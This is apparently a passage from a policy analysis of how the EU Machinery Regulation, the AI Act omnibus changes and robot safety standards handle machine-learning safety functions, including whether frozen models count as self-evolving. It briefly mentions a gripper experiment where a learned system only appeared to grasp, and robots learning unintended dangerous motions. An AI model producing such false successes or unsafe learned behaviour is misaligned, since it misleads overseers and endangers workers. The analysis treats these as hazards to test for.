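The European Parliament lists six categories of product for which the maker's own assessment is not enough. A notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved for the purpose, must examine these products. Four of the categories cover conventional products, such as vehicle lifts. The other two cover safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning, and machines with such systems built in.

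Both learning categories cover only systems that ensure a safety function, meaning one that protects people from a risk. A trained camera system that detects people and stops the box-carrying robot needs an outside assessor (a notified body), but the policy that drives the robot usually doesn't. Even if a machine has a built-in learning safety system, the special procedure applies only to that system. A conventional device for detecting people is on a different list, and its maker can assess it without a notified body by fully applying harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

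This arrangement is reasonable when fixed limits can make a robot safe, because the assessor examines the part that protects people whatever the policy does. It is much weaker for a robot that cooks or gives out medicine, because no outsider has to examine the policy.

The arrangement also gives makers a reason to avoid calling a learned function a safety function. Beckers (2025), in *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz*, considers it difficult at present to prove rigorously that AI is safe, and recommends assistance functions that don't formally count towards reducing risk. A camera that slows the robot near people could be such a function if a certified scanner would stop the robot anyway. However, workers who see the camera slow the robot every day may start to rely on it, so a tester should find out what happens when it fails.

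### Does a frozen policy count as self-evolving?

The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". A system that continues to learn while in use clearly qualifies, but Intertek (2025) points out that most systems ship with fixed weights. The number of products that need an outside assessor therefore depends on whether these systems also qualify.

Intertek, a testing company, argues that frozen systems count because their unpredictability comes more from having learned than from when they learned. The Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* uses a similar working definition, which covers software that uses machine learning and relies on generalisations from data, whether it is trained before or during use. Both organisations sell assessments, so the wide definition brings them more customers. Their view may be right, but it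 isn't settled law.

The wording of Annex III favours a narrower reading, because it refers to an evolution during the machine's life and to a learning phase, and a frozen network does not evolve after the sale. The test body of the German accident insurers, DGUV, distinguishes systems that stop learning, and then always behave in the same way, from systems that continue to learn. Its principle that continuous learning must not dangerously affect safety functions applies only to systems that continue to learn.

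The drafting history fits both readings. The Commission's 2021 proposal listed AI systems that ensure safety functions, and Agence Europe's *MEPs tighten control conditions on AI driven machines* described the Parliament's version as covering machinery that uses AI. The final text refers instead to self-evolving behaviour that uses machine learning. Lawmakers may have wanted to exclude frozen networks, or to exclude only AI that follows hand-written rules.

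The wide reading makes more sense for outside assessment, because a frozen person detector can miss a child in an unusual costume, and its maker cannot find that weakness by reading the program. The wide reading works less well for "intended evolution", because a frozen policy has none until somebody updates it. Still, a term normally has one meaning throughout a law. If the wide reading is adopted, frozen robots must also stay within a defined task and movement space, which adds little burden for their makers.

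The Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation, but progress on AI has been slow. Minutes of the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025) explain that the guide will offer examples and best practice, and that only the Court of Justice can give binding interpretations. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group (2025) had 41 people working on AI and software in safety functions, and expected draft texts by January 2026. In April, its *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) described a "wide variety of positions". Experts were still discussing comments on a base text written by the leader of the AI work.

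Industry groups asked for the AI provisions to be delayed by at least 24 months, until the work on interpretation is complete, according to IBF Solutions, a product safety consultancy. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) replied that notified bodies can start work without harmonised standards. Accreditors can review the bodies' procedures, check that their staff are competent and watch demonstrations on test models. The unions are right that assessors can start, but that doesn't help a maker who doesn't know whether its frozen camera system needs an assessor. The safest course is to plan for one.

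### The AI Act after the 2026 changes

Only a few provisions of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, now apply directly to machinery. The Act was going to add its own requirements for high-risk AI in machines, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this in July 2026. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) therefore calls the Machinery Regulation the primary framework for the technical compliance of AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

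*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those for risk management, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. But they may do little for worst-case testing. Under the AI Act, developers test a high-risk system against measures and thresholds that suit its intended purpose. If the Commission copies this approach, the new text will be closer to the design reading.

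The change was controversial for a long time, as KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes. Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue the trade union side in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*. In their example, a forklift's AI should apply the emergency brake when a worker steps out from behind some boxes, but it fails to recognise the person, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Ståhl and Romani object that workers must wait up to two years for safeguards, and that standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee.

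The delay is a real drawback, but the move to machinery law did not cause all of it. The same omnibus postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for products to August 2028, so the move adds no delay if the Commission finishes on time. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation also deals with the missing record. Software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines must record data on their safety decisions, and the maker must keep it for a year. Whether this covers the forklift depends on the unresolved question about frozen systems. The record is only for authorities that check compliance, so the driver may never see it.

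Ståhl and Romani also fear that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude AI-supported braking. According to the recitals of the omnibus, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems meant solely for assistance, automation or convenience don't count. A brake meant to prevent collisions clearly has a safety function, but a provider could describe a similar product as driver assistance. Authorities should consider what the product does and how the maker advertises it, as well as the label in the manual.

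### What the main standards test

Standards turn these general duties into measurable requirements. If a maker follows a harmonised standard (one whose reference the EU has published), authorities presume the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

There are few standards yet for AI in machinery. In April 2025, the representative of the European standards bodies knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI. A year later, at the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), officials reported on a review of about 670 existing standards for use under the new regulation. They planned to add restrictions where a standard does not cover new requirements such as AI safety. A robot could therefore meet an established standard without its learned safety functions being presumed acceptable.

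Makers may rely on AI Act standards in the meantime. IBF Solutions reports that the first, EN 18286, was published in the EU's Official Journal in October 2026. It covers quality management, so it sets out how a provider should organise its work but does not include a test for a robot.

| Standard | Status in late 2026 | Main subject | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025, industrial robots | Published | Stopping, speed, force, safety functions and the layout of the workplace | Intended use, plus some measures of capability |
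| ISO 13482, service robots | 2014 edition published, new edition at final approval in September | Contact, stability and wrong autonomous decisions | Intended use |
| ISO 25785-1, legged industrial robots | Unpublished | Robots that must actively keep their balance | Industrial use |
| UL 3300, consumer and service robots | Published | Electric shock, fire, batteries and moving parts | Intended use and foreseeable misuse |
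| UL 4600, autonomous products | Published | The safety case for the whole product | Stated operating conditions |

ISO 10218 has separate parts for the robot and for its application, because an arm that is safe in one workplace may be dangerous in another. The 2025 edition incorporates the earlier guidance on contact between robots and people. It also classifies robots by mass, force and speed, with less demanding requirements for small, weak and slow ones. Because the classes are based on the limits of what a robot can do, a robot's class remains valid after retraining if the policy cannot change those limits. The workplace assessment still starts from the planned tasks.

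The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 directly addresses wrong autonomous decisions, under which a manufacturer can make them less likely or limit the harm they cause. This approach suits a learned policy well, but someone has to think of a wrong decision before testing for it.

Humanoids have no dedicated standard yet. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarises a guide that examined five planned ISO texts for humanoid and legged robots, none of which had been published at the time. ISO 25785-1 was the most likely to cover a humanoid that walks in a factory, but had no publication date. The same humanoid may fall under different standards depending on whether it works on a production line or serves customers. This is a problem for generalist robots, whose makers advertise them for both.

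UL 4600, written mainly for self-driving vehicles, comes closest to worst-case testing. It requires a safety case that covers machine learning and later changes to the product, and an independent assessor examines that case. But the standard sets no limit on acceptable risk, and the developer chooses the operating conditions, so two developers could accept very different levels of risk.

ISO 12100, the more general standard that most machine makers follow for risk assessment, may soon go further than the law. IBF Solutions reports that the draft of its new European edition addresses AI behaviour that develops in unintended ways. A robot that learns to reach across people would fit that description, but would hardly count as an "intended evolution", the regulation's term. The revision is not finished, and in April 2026 the expert group discussed a conflict between the draft and the regulation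 over physical guards.

### Consumer products in the United States

The United States has no general requirement that household robots be approved before sale. Makers mostly rely on voluntary standards such as UL 3300, but children's products need third-party testing against mandatory rules. A company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must report it to the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours, and the agency can seek a recall.

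A robot maker could therefore sell a learning robot in the United States without testing what it might learn. If the robot later learned something dangerous, the maker's duties would depend on the danger, even if the maker never designed that behaviour. This puts some pressure on makers, but owners may discover the problem first. The assessment order the agency's staff proposed in 2021 would be closer to the capability reading than current American practice.

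### Is foreseeability the right boundary?

Makers have good reasons to want their duties limited to what is foreseeable. They need to know before the sale what the law requires, and nobody can test every behaviour that a robot might acquire over ten years. If an owner deliberately trains the box-carrying robot to push boxes onto people, most of the blame belongs to the owner. More also becomes foreseeable with experience. For example, after the experiment with the gripper that only appeared to grasp, a maker that relies on camera judgements should expect false successes.

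The main argument against this boundary is that training regularly produces behaviour nobody foresaw. A maker that studies its policy closely will foresee more hazards, and so have more to test, than one that barely studies it. Courts can reduce this problem by asking what a competent maker would have found, but engineers may not agree on that for a new kind of policy. Annex III also ties foreseeability to the date of sale. A robot sold in 2027 could still be learning in 2035, using training methods that don't exist yet.

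Other rules cover part of this gap. Under the Machinery Regulation, authorities can order a maker to correct or recall a machine that presents a risk, even if it complies with Annex III. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, requires courts to consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. According to its recitals, a maker who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. This gives makers a strong financial reason to test for behaviour they did not intend. But authorities and courts usually act only after somebody has noticed a danger, often because of an injury.

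Much of the disagreement depends on how precisely a maker must foresee a hazard. Nobody could predict that one afternoon of demonstrations would teach the box-carrying robot to reach across a particular worker. But the list of its capabilities shows that the arm can reach a seated person's face, and new training could send it there. If makers must foresee only the kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events, then most of the physical harm the robot could learn to do is foreseeable, and the design and capability readings lead to similar tests.

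The word "intended" is still an obstacle, because a foreseeable side effect of training may not count as an intended evolution. The Commission could say in its guide that an evolution is intended whenever the maker intends the robot to learn, whatever it then learns. The Court of Justice could disagree, but until it rules, makers would know to include side effects in their test plans.
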